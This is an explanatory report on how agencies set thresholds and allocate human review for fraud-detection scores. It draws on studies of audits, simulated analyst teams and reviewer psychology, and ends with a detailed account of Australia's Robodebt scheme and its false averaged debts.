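An agency can also save reviews by using two thresholds, as American law schools do with applications. It ignores low scores, acts automatically on high ones and gives reviewers the claims in between. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, analyse this arrangement for a fixed number of reviews. They show that if false alarms and misses are equally bad, reviewers should take the cases closest to a probability of 50%, where an automatic decision is most likely to be wrong.

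This differs from the advice to start at the top of the list because the default outcome is different. If the agency ignores unread flags, a review gains p × B, which is greatest for the highest scores. If it acts on high scores without review, reviewing one of them helps only when the claim is sound, so the gain is (1 − p) × H. With the earlier values of £1,000 for B and £4,000 for H, a review is worth most at p = 80%, where the two gains are equal.

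With 1,000 reviews, the best band for the running example runs from about 41% to 90%. The agency acts without review on about 240 claims above the band, and it stops about 860 wrong claims in total instead of 752. But about 11 of the 240 claims are sound, and those claimants suffer £4,000 of harm each. The shortage of reviewers lowers the upper threshold to 90%. With enough reviewers, the agency would act automatically only above 98.75%, where it would stop almost no sound claims.

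If the scores were too high and only 60% of those 240 claims were wrong, the agency would be acting against nearly 100 people with correct claims. Muric and Minton assume calibrated scores and perfect reviewers. They also applied their method to their company's record-matching software and estimated excellent results with fewer than 3% of cases reviewed. But they had no correct answers to compare with and calculated the results from the scores themselves, so the exercise is not evidence that the scores can be trusted.

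### Faults that no reviewer sees

When staff review only the highest scores, the agency learns the outcomes of only the cases it chose to review. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes it in online shopping, where analysts might examine 5% of purchases, chosen because the model was unsure about them. A shop that declines a purchase never finds out whether it was fraudulent, so the record of past cases is a poor sample for training the next model.

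The gap can last indefinitely. In another simulation, Lykouris and Weng gave a learning algorithm two types of post. Half of the first type and 95% of the second were harmful. Posts of the first type stayed online for longer, so the algorithm treated them as more urgent and always put them first for review. It never had a single post of the second type reviewed, so it never learned that nearly all of them were harmful. Lykouris and Weng fixed this by reserving a place at the front of the queue for one post at a time from a type whose harmfulness was still uncertain. A benefit monitor could similarly miss a new kind of fraud for years without any drop in its measured precision.

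A random audit can find such faults, but it needs to be large. If a share b of cases is faulty, the chance that n random cases include no fault is (1 − b)^n. This chance falls to 5% when b is about 3/n, so an auditor who finds no faults in n cases can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 3/n. That limit is 3% for 100 cases and 0.1% for 3,000. If reviewers recognise only half the faults, each limit doubles.

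In the running example, the monitor leaves 93,500 claims unflagged, of which 400 (0.43%) are wrong. An audit of 100 unflagged claims would find no wrong ones about two times in three. The agency could then rule out only fault rates above 3%, and a 3% rate would mean about 2,800 missed claims and a recall of 36%. The true recall is 80%.

Planted test cases measure recall with far fewer reviews. The agency creates 100 claims with known faults, mixes them with the real ones and counts how many the monitor flags. If it flags 80, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 71% to 87%, however rare real faults are. If the planted claims continue through the second screen to reviewers who don't know which claims are planted, the agency can measure the recall of the whole system. The agency can also get a rough count of all faults by dividing the number of correct flags by recall, so 1,600 correct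 flags at 80% recall gives about 2,000 faults.

But planted cases measure recall only for the kinds of fault that the testers thought to plant. If real fraudsters are more careful than the testers, the estimate is too high. Only a random audit can find a kind of fault that nobody had imagined, so an agency needs random audits as well as planted cases.

### Tax audits that also estimate the total loss

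The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long used separate audits for these two purposes. It audits suspicious tax returns to recover money, and about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) asked in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* whether one set of audits could serve both purposes.

The simulations used random audits from 2006 to 2014, for which the correct outcome of every return was known. In each simulated year, an algorithm chose 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000, received the results a year later, and estimated the average underpayment in the whole pool. One method always chose the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. Another chose most returns this way and the rest at random. Both used a model to estimate the average.

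A third method, devised for the study, sorts returns into bands by predicted underpayment and picks returns to audit at random, with a higher chance of selection in the higher bands. Because every return's chance is known, analysts can correct for the uneven selection by weighting the audited returns, so that one with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 returns.

| Choice of audits | Tax recovered | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found less than $200 |
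|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Random within bands | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The first three methods recovered similar sums, with differences within the margin of error. Using only the highest predictions gave a badly biased estimate of the average because the model was trained mostly on suspicious returns. A random sample of only 10% cut this bias by more than half.

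Henderson and colleagues favour the method with bands because it is unbiased by design, which they regard as essential for many official statistics. Its estimates are right on average but vary widely between runs. Its typical error, counting both bias and spread, is about 25%, compared with about 10% for the method that added some random audits. An agency that wants the best figure for this year could reasonably accept a little bias, but one that compares figures over many years has more reason to avoid it, since a persistent bias doesn't average out.

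Random audits were also fairly productive in these data, where nearly half found at least $200. Switching reviews to random audits loses more detections when faults are rare. If the benefit agency replaced the 100 lowest-ranked of its 1,000 reviews with random audits, it would find about two wrong claims instead of about 50. Choosing at random within bands reduces this loss, because the agency can use most of the random reviews on claims just below the threshold and spread a few over the rest.

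### More reviewers or a better monitor

An agency with money to spare can hire reviewers or improve its monitor. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares these options for programmes that hand out something useful, such as tutoring or vaccines. The prediction-access ratio is the gain from serving slightly more people divided by the gain from predicting slightly better. If a predictor explains a share v of the variation in how much people benefit, and the programme can serve a share a of the population, the ratio is roughly

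√v / a

If a predictor explains 4% of the variation (so √v = 0.2) and a programme serves 1% of people, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.01, or 20. Serving one more percentage point of the population does about 20 times as much good as raising √v by 0.01, so expansion is the better investment unless it costs over 20 times as much. The formula is approximate, and Perdomo proves it only for programmes that serve less than 5% of the population.

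Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, consider a problem closer to fraud detection, in which an agency wants to find as many members of a target group as it can. They show that a small increase in the number of people screened helps at least as much as an equal improvement in prediction if the predictor explains between 15% and 85% of the variation, the target group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and the agency screens no more people than the group contains. Better prediction matters most when the predictor explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and the agency can screen exactly as many people as the group contains.

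They tested this on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. About 15% of these jobseekers' spells of unemployment lasted over a year. Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for such predictions. Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the highest predicted risk found 28% of the long-term unemployed, and screening 25% found 56%. To find three-quarters of them, an employment office would have to screen about 40% of all jobseekers. Replacing the model with a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper reduced the share found by 1% to 8%. The office could make up this loss by screening a few more people.

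In the benefit example too, it matters how the number of reviews compares with the number of wrong claims. At a base rate of 2%, there are 2,000 wrong claims and 1,000 reviews. A perfect monitor would raise the number found from 752 to 1,000, the most that staff can review. Doubling the staff would raise it to 1,101 with the same monitor. At a base rate of 0.1%, there are only 100 wrong claims, and 1,000 reviews find about 55 of them. Doubling the staff would find 11 more. Lowering the monitor's false positive rate from 5% to 2.8%, at a recall of 80%, would give the same improvement without extra staff, and a perfect monitor would find all 100.

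The answer also depends on how the agency measures success. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) modelled a cash-transfer programme with survey data from 4,694 Ethiopian households. Collecting data cost $13 per household, and each transfer was $100. When success was measured by the number of poor households reached, a programme that collected data on 20% of households and gave transfers to 5% had the balance about right. When the very poorest were given more weight, the same programme should have spent less on transfers and more on data. Both results apply the shadow-price logic that, at the best balance, the last dollar spent on data does as much good as the last dollar spent on transfers.

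None of these three studies counts harm to people the system selects by mistake. Perdomo explicitly excludes interventions that may do harm, and the German study assumes that unnecessary screening is harmless. But a fraud investigation can harm the person investigated. In the running example at the 2% base rate, the second thousand reviews would catch 349 more wrong claims and put about 650 more people with sound claims under investigation. The gain after staff costs is £299,000. If the harm to each of those 650 people from delayed payments, lost working time and distress is worth more than about £460, the extra reviews do more harm than good.

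## Simulations of review teams and experiments on human reviewers

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that reviewers never make mistakes and that it doesn't matter who gets which case. Computer scientists have relaxed these assumptions by simulating teams of fraud analysts. Simulations let researchers compare many ways of organising the work, but the researchers have to make up how the analysts behave. Psychologists have tested real people, usually on simpler tasks than reviewing a benefit claim.

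### Sharing out cases among simulated analysts

*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) simulates 50 analysts reviewing a million synthetic bank account applications, which were modelled on anonymised real ones. Each analyst gives the correct answer, flipped with a probability that depends on the applicant's details and, for most analysts, on the monitor's score. Some rely heavily on the score, some consider only a few details, and some are especially likely to wrongly refuse older applicants.

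Each analyst can take a limited number of cases per batch. A batch has 250 or 5,000 applications and represents a period such as a working day. The team can review up to 20% or 50% of a batch, and in some runs half the analysts are absent. The monitor automatically refuses the 5% of applications with the highest scores. Analysts decide the applications with the next-highest scores until they reach their limits, and the system accepts the rest. This is the two-threshold arrangement from the previous section, and the number of available analysts determines the lower threshold.

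The simplest method gives cases to analysts at random, up to each analyst's limit. Two others use a second model to predict which analysts will make mistakes on which cases. One assigns the cases one at a time, and the other looks for the best assignment for the whole batch. The study scored mistakes in units of one missed fraud, which it treated as equal to about 19 wrongly refused applications.

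Without analysts, the cost was 918. With a mixed team, random assignment reduced it to between 746 and 768, but the two more sophisticated methods only to between 765 and 790. Alves and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to predict which analysts would miss one. Letting the team review 50% of applications instead of 20% changed the cost under random assignment by less than 2%, presumably because the extra applications had low scores and few were fraudulent.

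A team of only analysts who relied heavily on the score did worse, with a cost of about 815 under random assignment, although these analysts were individually about as accurate as the others. This is probably because their mistakes overlapped with the monitor's, which also weakens a second screen. They were also easier to predict, so dividing up the whole batch worked better than random assignment for this team.

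A later study, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), had more success with smaller teams. It divided flagged applications among nine simulated analysts and a model, giving each about a tenth. A program learned from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst to estimate how likely each analyst was to decide a given case correctly, then searched for the best division of cases within the workload limits. Only one analyst had seen each past case, as would be normal in an office.

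The study reports an average cost reduction of 8.4%. Compared with random assignment, the program reduced costs by about 1% to 19% across six scenarios, which differed in the number of flags and the relative cost of the two kinds of mistake. It was clearly better than the alternatives in five scenarios. In the sixth, it was no better than random assignment, and its predictions of which analysts would be right were worse than chance.

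The program could learn the analysts' weaknesses because the researchers had generated those weaknesses with a formula. Real analysts' mistakes may be less regular. Alves and colleagues warn that a program like this could send the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose results would look worse in a performance review. They suggest periodically giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide new training data.

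### Adjusting the threshold to the workload

Assigning cases well does not help if there are too many of them. Shen and Kurshan (2020), in *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems*, write that banks usually set fixed thresholds from historical data, and that in busy periods the flags they drop unread can exceed 30% of staff capacity. They trained a program to choose one of 11 thresholds every hour, based on the time of day, the fraud caught and missed so far, and how much of the day's review budget was left. It learned to flag cautiously in the early hours and towards the end of the day, and more freely during business hours.

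They tested the adaptive threshold on card transactions from the last three months of 2016. It caught $334,000 more in fraud than it missed, about 5% better than the $317,000 achieved by the best fixed threshold. This is a demanding comparison because a bank could have identified the best fixed threshold only in hindsight.

However, Shen and Kurshan assumed a generous review budget, with staff able to handle 500 flags a day, a quarter of the roughly 2,000 daily transactions in the data. They also set no separate penalty for false flags and assumed that 90% of flags would be resolved within an hour. The study therefore supports adjusting the threshold during the day, but it gives little idea of how much a bank would gain if it could review only a tiny fraction of its payments.

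Reviewers have much less time in Brazil's instant payment system, Pix. Transfers take seconds, and the sender's bank cannot reverse them. The bank may hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, but if nobody has reviewed it by then, the money goes through. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated this system with about 1.1 million accounts and 36 million transfers a month, of which 0.0056% were fraudulent. The standard team had six analysts, who were busy about 80% of the time and took a median of six minutes per case.

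One rule they tested uses a fixed threshold for review and automatically blocks the highest-scoring transfers. Another blocks nothing automatically but raises its threshold as the queue gets longer. The table shows how much of their money the victims lost under each rule and how many flags expired before anyone reviewed them.

| Rule | Money lost, six analysts | Money lost, three analysts | Flags expired, six analysts | Flags expired, three analysts |
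|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 78.5% | 78.5% | none raised | none raised |
| Fixed threshold, highest scores blocked | 12.1% | 32.0% | 2% | 77% |
| Threshold rises with the queue | 22.1% | 31.4% | 1% | 12% |

With six analysts, the fixed rule lost much less money, because it stopped the most suspicious transfers without using staff time. With three, it kept raising flags that nobody could review, and its advantage disappeared. An early set of runs suggested that the queue-based rule was better with four analysts. Zeimarani and colleagues then decided what would count as confirmation, ran ten more simulations, and did not confirm this result.

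The analysts' schedule mattered as well as their number. With six analysts, 52% of the fixed rule's flags expired when working hours were spread evenly over day and night, but only 2% expired when the same total hours followed the pattern of incoming transfers. An office could make this change without hiring anyone or improving its monitor.

The simulated analysts also produced false positives. Over 20 days, the fixed rule with six analysts refused about 404 legitimate transfers, and analysts made 361 of those decisions. They wrongly refused only 3% of the legitimate transfers they reviewed, but they reviewed a large number. Automatic blocking was the greater danger when the scores were poor. In one test with very noisy scores, so many transfers reached the maximum score that the fixed rule blocked about 423,000 legitimate ones. The queue-based rule failed at a lower noise level because its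 threshold had reached its upper limit, and 99% of its flags expired.

Zeimarani and colleagues fitted parts of the model to statistics from Brazil's central bank. Under the official recovery procedure, the simulation returned 9.6% of the contested money, close to the actual 9.0% in 2025, but it did not reproduce the higher rate of early 2026. They had no public data on the analysts, so they assumed a review time of six minutes, the cost of a wrongly blocked transfer, and the share of frauds an analyst recognises, which ranged from 50% for one kind of refund scam to 85% for stolen accounts. The results for three and six analysts depend on these assumptions, so a bank could not use them to decide how many people to hire.

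A simulated analyst is also as careful with the thousandth false flag as with the first. Under the fixed rule, only about 6% of the flagged transfers were payments by fraud victims. Experiments with real people suggest that precision this low would affect how they work.

### Missing what is rarely there

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects, a task loosely based on baggage screening. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. When tools were rare, volunteers also gave up on a picture without a tool in less time than they typically needed to find one.

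In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) offered a more reassuring explanation of why people miss rare targets. People who answer "no" hundreds of times in a row start pressing the key too quickly, and often realise at once that they have made a mistake. Volunteers who could correct their previous answer missed far fewer rare targets.

An undo button might therefore help staff who clear hundreds of flags with a click each. It would probably do less for a caseworker who spends half an hour on a file, since few people close such a file by accident. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) also found a cause of missed targets other than hasty key presses. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* concluded that when targets are rare, people remain just as able to tell them from other objects but demand more evidence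 before reporting one. In the terms used here, reviewers raise their own threshold when faults are rare. Short retraining sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped volunteers keep a better threshold afterwards.

Experts at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. They may have read more carefully because the second session was obviously a test, but the difference is large.

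Checking a benefit claim differs from inspecting an image because it also involves phone calls and payslips. If caseworkers nevertheless behave similarly, this is a problem for random audits, where reviewers see fewer faults than in any other kind of review. In the running example, about 20 claims in a random audit of 1,000 would be wrong. Reviewers who missed 30% of them would find 14, and the agency would estimate a base rate of 1.4% instead of 2%. It would also overestimate its monitor's recall, because the auditors would miss some of the same wrong claims as the monitor. By contrast, three-quarters of the 1,000 highest-scoring claims are wrong, so reviewers checking those would get regular practice at finding faults.

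### Ignoring warnings and obeying them

In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), students worked on a demanding computer task while receiving warnings, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true, depending on the group. For about 90% of the students, the share of warnings they responded to roughly matched the share that were true. The others tended to respond to nearly all or nearly none.

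Responding to warnings only as often as they are correct is a poor strategy when the warnings look alike, because if one is worth responding to, they all are. In the running example, 24.6% of flags are correct. Staff who took only that share of flags seriously, without being able to tell which were correct, would dismiss about 1,200 of the 1,600 wrong claims that the monitor had flagged. A real caseworker can usually tell some flags apart after opening the file, so the loss should be smaller. It would still not appear in the monitor's own statistics, because the monitor had flagged the dismissed claims correctly.

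People can also trust a machine too much, which researchers call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task, with or without a computer aid that monitored the instruments. The aid was usually right, and the students knew that the instruments were always right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The first result suggests that benefit agency staff may treat an unflagged claim as one that the computer has approved.

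Later evidence is less consistent. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They tested whether people were more likely to follow a prediction that conflicted with other evidence if it came from an algorithm rather than a human expert. None of the experiments showed such a preference. This does not show that the participants used the advice well, since people may also defer too much to human experts. In the second experiment, participants followed advice from either source more often when it matched a stereotype, but the civil servants in the third did not.

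Some reviewers resist a machine's advice. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) describes an experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos in which education experts graded student work using suggested grades. The suggestions were identical, but one group believed they came from an AI and the other believed they came from a person. The experts who thought they were checking an AI corrected suggestions that seemed too harsh more than the other group did.

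### Caseworkers and risk scores

The evidence on professional fraud investigators is much thinner. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) warns that examiners in US federal agencies may rely too much on a risk score and may prefer cases that resemble fraud they already know. Ugale regards both risks as predictable results of making decisions under pressure, and wants agencies to use pilots and audits to examine how staff use a tool, as well as whether the model is accurate. The argument is a sensible extension of the laboratory findings, but it is a prediction and provides no error rate that an agency could use in planning.

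Examiners' preference for familiar patterns would be particularly hard to notice. If they dismiss flags on unfamiliar kinds of fraud, the next model will learn from their verdicts to stop raising such flags, and its measured precision could even rise.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a similar risk with Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide whether people are entitled to benefits. Caseworkers formally make the final decision, but if they believe the software simply applies the law, they may accept a wrong result, and an eligible person may lose a benefit. The study presents this as a possible failure and does not measure how often it happens.

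Studies of child welfare offices have found that staff act more independently of their tools. According to *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), caseworkers in several field studies knew the limits of their risk tools and overrode wrong recommendations. Some changed the information they entered to get the result they thought was right. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined one such office where a technical fault had caused the tool to display some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

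Those staff had other information about the families and could notice when a score made no sense. A fraud examiner who has little information on file and whose manager counts closed cases has fewer chances to notice. Changing the inputs also has a drawback, even when it protects a family, because it makes the office's records inaccurate and a later model may learn from them.

### Finding out how a real office performs

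A simulation contains the correct answer for every case, including those that nobody reviews, so it can reveal weaknesses in a plan, such as a fixed threshold that keeps raising flags after half the team has left. Laboratory experiments also have known answers, and researchers can vary how often faults occur to show that rarity itself makes people miss a larger share of them. But volunteers who look at pictures for an hour don't face the career pressures of benefit reviewers or deal with claimants. The 30% miss rate therefore suggests that the problem may be serious, but it is a poor estimate of the miss rate in a benefit office.

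An office usually cannot get that estimate from its own records. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that data for judging a new system come from decisions made under the old one. If reviewers close nine flags out of ten, they may be right each time or they may have stopped reading carefully, and the closed files would look much the same either way.

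A manager could tell the difference by having a second person review a random sample of closed flags without knowing the first verdict, or by mixing planted cases into the normal workload, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. To measure how much the score influences reviewers, the manager would need to compare reviewers randomly assigned to see it with reviewers randomly assigned not to. DWP hides the score from everyone for one of its models, according to Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*. This prevents staff from deferring to the score but makes that comparison impossible.

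## Robodebt and Michigan: inquiries into flags that became debts without review

Until 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, ignored the flags that its staff had no time to review. It then began turning these flags into debts under the Robodebt scheme, which lasted until November 2019. In the US state of Michigan, a computer system called MiDAS issued fraud findings against unemployed people between 2013 and 2015, many without any staff involvement. Both governments later cancelled most of these debts and findings.

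The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, gives the fullest account of Robodebt. The legal blog barnoldlaw reproduces its overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's earlier report, Glenn's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), is a good source on how the system worked, but its conclusion that the system followed the law proved wrong, partly because officials misled the Ombudsman.

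### How averaging created false debts

Australia's tax office has records of what each employer paid each worker over a tax year, which runs from July to June. The Department of Human Services (DHS) had records of what each claimant had declared for each fortnight on benefit, and it had been comparing the two since 2004. The law bases benefit on a person's income in each fortnight, so an annual total can't show whether DHS paid too much.

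Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in total. The job ends, and from January to June the person claims benefit and correctly declares no earnings. The tax office has a record of A$26,000 and DHS has a record of no earnings, so the data match flags the case, although both records are right.

Robodebt then spread the A$26,000 over the employment period the employer had reported. Employers did not have to give exact dates and could report the whole tax year. If they did, the system divided A$26,000 by 26 and assumed the person had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 on benefit. Suppose, for simplicity, that benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The false overpayment is then A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, and a 10% penalty adds A$585.

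With the correct dates, averaging would have given A$2,000 a fortnight up to December, nothing afterwards, and no debt. But even accurate start and end dates can hide gaps in employment. Glenn gives the example of a student who works two weeks in each holiday but whose employer reports one continuous job. Students were especially exposed because the academic and tax years don't coincide, as Peter Whiteford, an expert for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

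The case of Ms H in the Ombudsman's report closely resembles the invented example. She stopped work in November 2010, moved, and claimed benefit. Her employer's record covered the whole tax year, and she received a bill for A$5,874.53. The next table shows her debt and the debts of five other complainants, before and after staff checked their actual earnings.

| Complainant | Debt based on averaging | Debt after reassessment |
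|---|---|---|
| Ms H | A$5,874.53 | A$0 |
| Ms C | A$4,386.09 | A$507.55 |
| Mr S | A$3,777.43 | A$0 |
| Ms G | A$2,914.20 | A$610.07 |
| Ms D | A$2,203.24 | A$332.21 |
| Ms B | A$1,441.64 | A$267.51 |

The Ombudsman chose these cases to illustrate problems, so they are not evidence about the average debt. They show that a correct flag can still lead to a badly wrong debt. Four of the six people had been overpaid, but DHS had billed them for about five to nine times what they owed.

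### From 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 letters a week

Before 2015, the data match produced roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. DHS ranked them by risk, using the size of the discrepancy and the time spent on benefit, and staff investigated about the top 20,000. Staff did not review the other 93%, and by default DHS took no action on them.

An officer who investigated a case read the file and contacted the claimant. This often cleared up simple mismatches, such as when a claimant had written "Maccas" instead of the employer's formal name. If an overpayment still seemed likely, the officer sent a legal notice asking for payslips. If those did not arrive, the officer used the department's legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The officer then entered the earnings for each fortnight and calculated any debt. DHS guidelines allowed averaging only after staff had tried every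 possible means of finding the actual income, and warned that averaging gave wrong results for people who had worked part of the year.

From the 2010–11 tax year onwards, DHS kept the matches it had not reviewed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, quotes an official who wrote in October 2014 of "the large number of matches we create with no capacity to complete". An analysis that month found 866,857 unexamined matches from three tax years, which would have taken staff 43 years to review at 20,000 a year. An email the following month gave slightly different figures for the current workload, with 260,000 people matched and capacity for about 30,000 reviews.

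DHS dealt with the backlog in stages.

| Period | Cases | How DHS calculated the debt |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | About 20,000 a year, those with the highest risk | From payslips or payroll records, with averaging as a last resort |
| From July 2015 | The next 100,000 by risk | Staff averaged the annual income by hand if the claimant gave no full answer |
| From July 2016 | All the rest, with 783,000 planned for 2016–17 | The computer averaged the annual income automatically |

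The online system began with about 1,000 people. In September 2016 DHS expanded it to 20,000 letters a week, contacting as many people each week as it had previously investigated in a year.

Each stage also went further down the risk ranking. Glenn noted that the last group probably included more discrepancies that would turn out not to be debts. The Royal Commission added that the 20,000 files already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money.

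### Who had to prove the debt

DHS previously had to find evidence of an overpayment before it could demand money, but under Robodebt the flag was enough unless the claimant disproved it. Officials had planned this from the start. A March 2014 paper proposed telling claimants what the tax data showed and inviting them to phone or do nothing. If they did nothing, DHS would apply the data.

In the 2016 version of Robodebt, a letter gave people 21 days to go online and "confirm" their income. If they did not respond to the letter or a reminder, the computer averaged their earnings and sent a bill. It did the same if they confirmed the annual figure, as many did because it was correct. Mr S, a casual security guard who claimed benefit only when he had no shifts, confirmed his figure and received a bill for A$3,777.

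To avoid averaging, people had to supply their earnings for each fortnight, sometimes from more than five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. When Ms H asked Centrelink to contact her former employer, staff told her this was her responsibility, even though DHS had the power to demand the records and she did not. DHS had also left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online.

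Many people never received the letter, because DHS used the last address it had on file. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. The Royal Commission concluded from this that about 60% of the planned cases would probably end in inaccurate debts, in a passage reprinted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Nobody had checked those debts against payslips, so the conclusion assumes that debts based on averaging were probably inaccurate. As a forecast of how often the system would use averaging, 60% was, if anything, too low. By late January 2017, DHS had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system.

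Once DHS had raised a debt, it could deduct money from a person's current benefit, take their tax refund or use debt collectors. Ms C told the minister that she had lost her job because of the stress and had been having suicidal thoughts. Two weeks later, a manual check reduced her debt by 88%. The Royal Commission knew of people who had died by suicide after DHS raised debts against them.

### The case for savings

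The officials who designed Robodebt had hundreds of thousands of discrepancies to deal with. Some were certainly overpayments, but the old method of recovering them was too expensive. In 2015 the government expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from Robodebt. The proposal that went to Cabinet estimated gross savings of A$1.1 billion from the 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 for every discrepancy on the list, including those that staff had ranked too low to investigate.

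DHS had several arguments for relying on the data. Employers had reported the income to the tax office, so the figures came from a third party with no reason to favour the department. Claimants had a chance to correct them. DHS also traced the practice of averaging back to the early 1980s. One official told the Royal Commission that, after discussions with the department's lawyers, the consensus was that wrong debts were already a risk and that reviews and appeals dealt with that risk effectively.

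DHS also had test results. In November 2014 an analyst applied averaging to cases from 2010–11 and found an overpayment in 94% of them. In the 2015 pilots, 69.6% of cases led to a debt, the average debt was A$2,546, and only 2% of people appealed.

These results measured how often averaging produced a debt, but DHS had nothing to compare the averages with, so it could not tell how often a debt existed. The person in the example who worked until December would have counted as a success. DHS could have tested the method on a sample of old cases in which staff had already obtained payroll records, comparing the result from averaged annual income with the result from the records. The Ombudsman asked whether DHS had modelled how many debts would be too high or too low, and it had not.

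The low appeal rate is also weak evidence, because people who never received a letter could not object to it, and the bills included no explanation of how DHS had calculated them.

In 2017 critics said the error rate was about 20%, the share of people who received a letter and turned out to have no debt. Glenn rejected this and noted that the share had been similar under manual investigation. He was right that it is reasonable to ask someone about a discrepancy and accept the explanation. But the figure doesn't show that the other 80% owed money, because most of their debts came from averaging and nobody had verified them. Under the old process an officer had usually seen payslips or payroll records before raising a debt, so a similar percentage meant something quite different.

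Robodebt cost more than it saved. According to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*, the government had budgeted for savings of A$4.7 billion, but the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million. The net loss was A$565 million, a figure a minister quoted from the Royal Commission's report in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The scheme was meant to reduce staffing, but part of its cost was for the many temporary staff DHS had to bring in to answer enquiries about it. These figures exclude the harm to people who received false bills, on which the action threshold described earlier largely depends.

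### Courts, refunds and accountability

The Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefit policy, had doubted from the beginning that averaging was legal. In late 2014 its lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 ministers were briefed that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that reached the Cabinet a month later did not mention averaging and stated that DHS would not change how it assessed income.

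Several later warnings also had no effect. Members of the appeals tribunal cancelled individual debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight. DHS recalculated those debts, did not appeal, and kept averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other claimants could not rely on them. In 2018 outside solicitors gave DSS a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but the department never had it finalised.

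Two women, Masterton and Amato, then took their cases to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady amount over exactly the period reported. In November the government stopped raising debts on averages alone and settled the Amato case, with a court declaration that averages alone could not establish a debt. In 2020 the government agreed to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

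Official totals for these debts range from about A$1.73 billion to A$1.76 billion. The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious' to senior public servants, judge finds* reports that in June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy put them at A$1.763 billion or more, asserted unlawfully against roughly 433,000 people. About 381,000 of those people had paid back A$751 million. In the same judgment, he approved a class action settlement that added A$112 million to the refunds already under way, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. By then the Commonwealth had conceded that it never had a proper legal basis for the debts.

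The 433,000 people had unlawful debts, but some of them had been overpaid, so it would be wrong to cite that figure as a count of false accusations. Nobody knows how many had been overpaid, because the government cancelled the debts without recalculating them.

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". It recommended, among other things, that agencies publish the rules behind automated decisions, that a public body have the power to audit those decisions, and that departments document the assumptions behind projected savings. It also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission.

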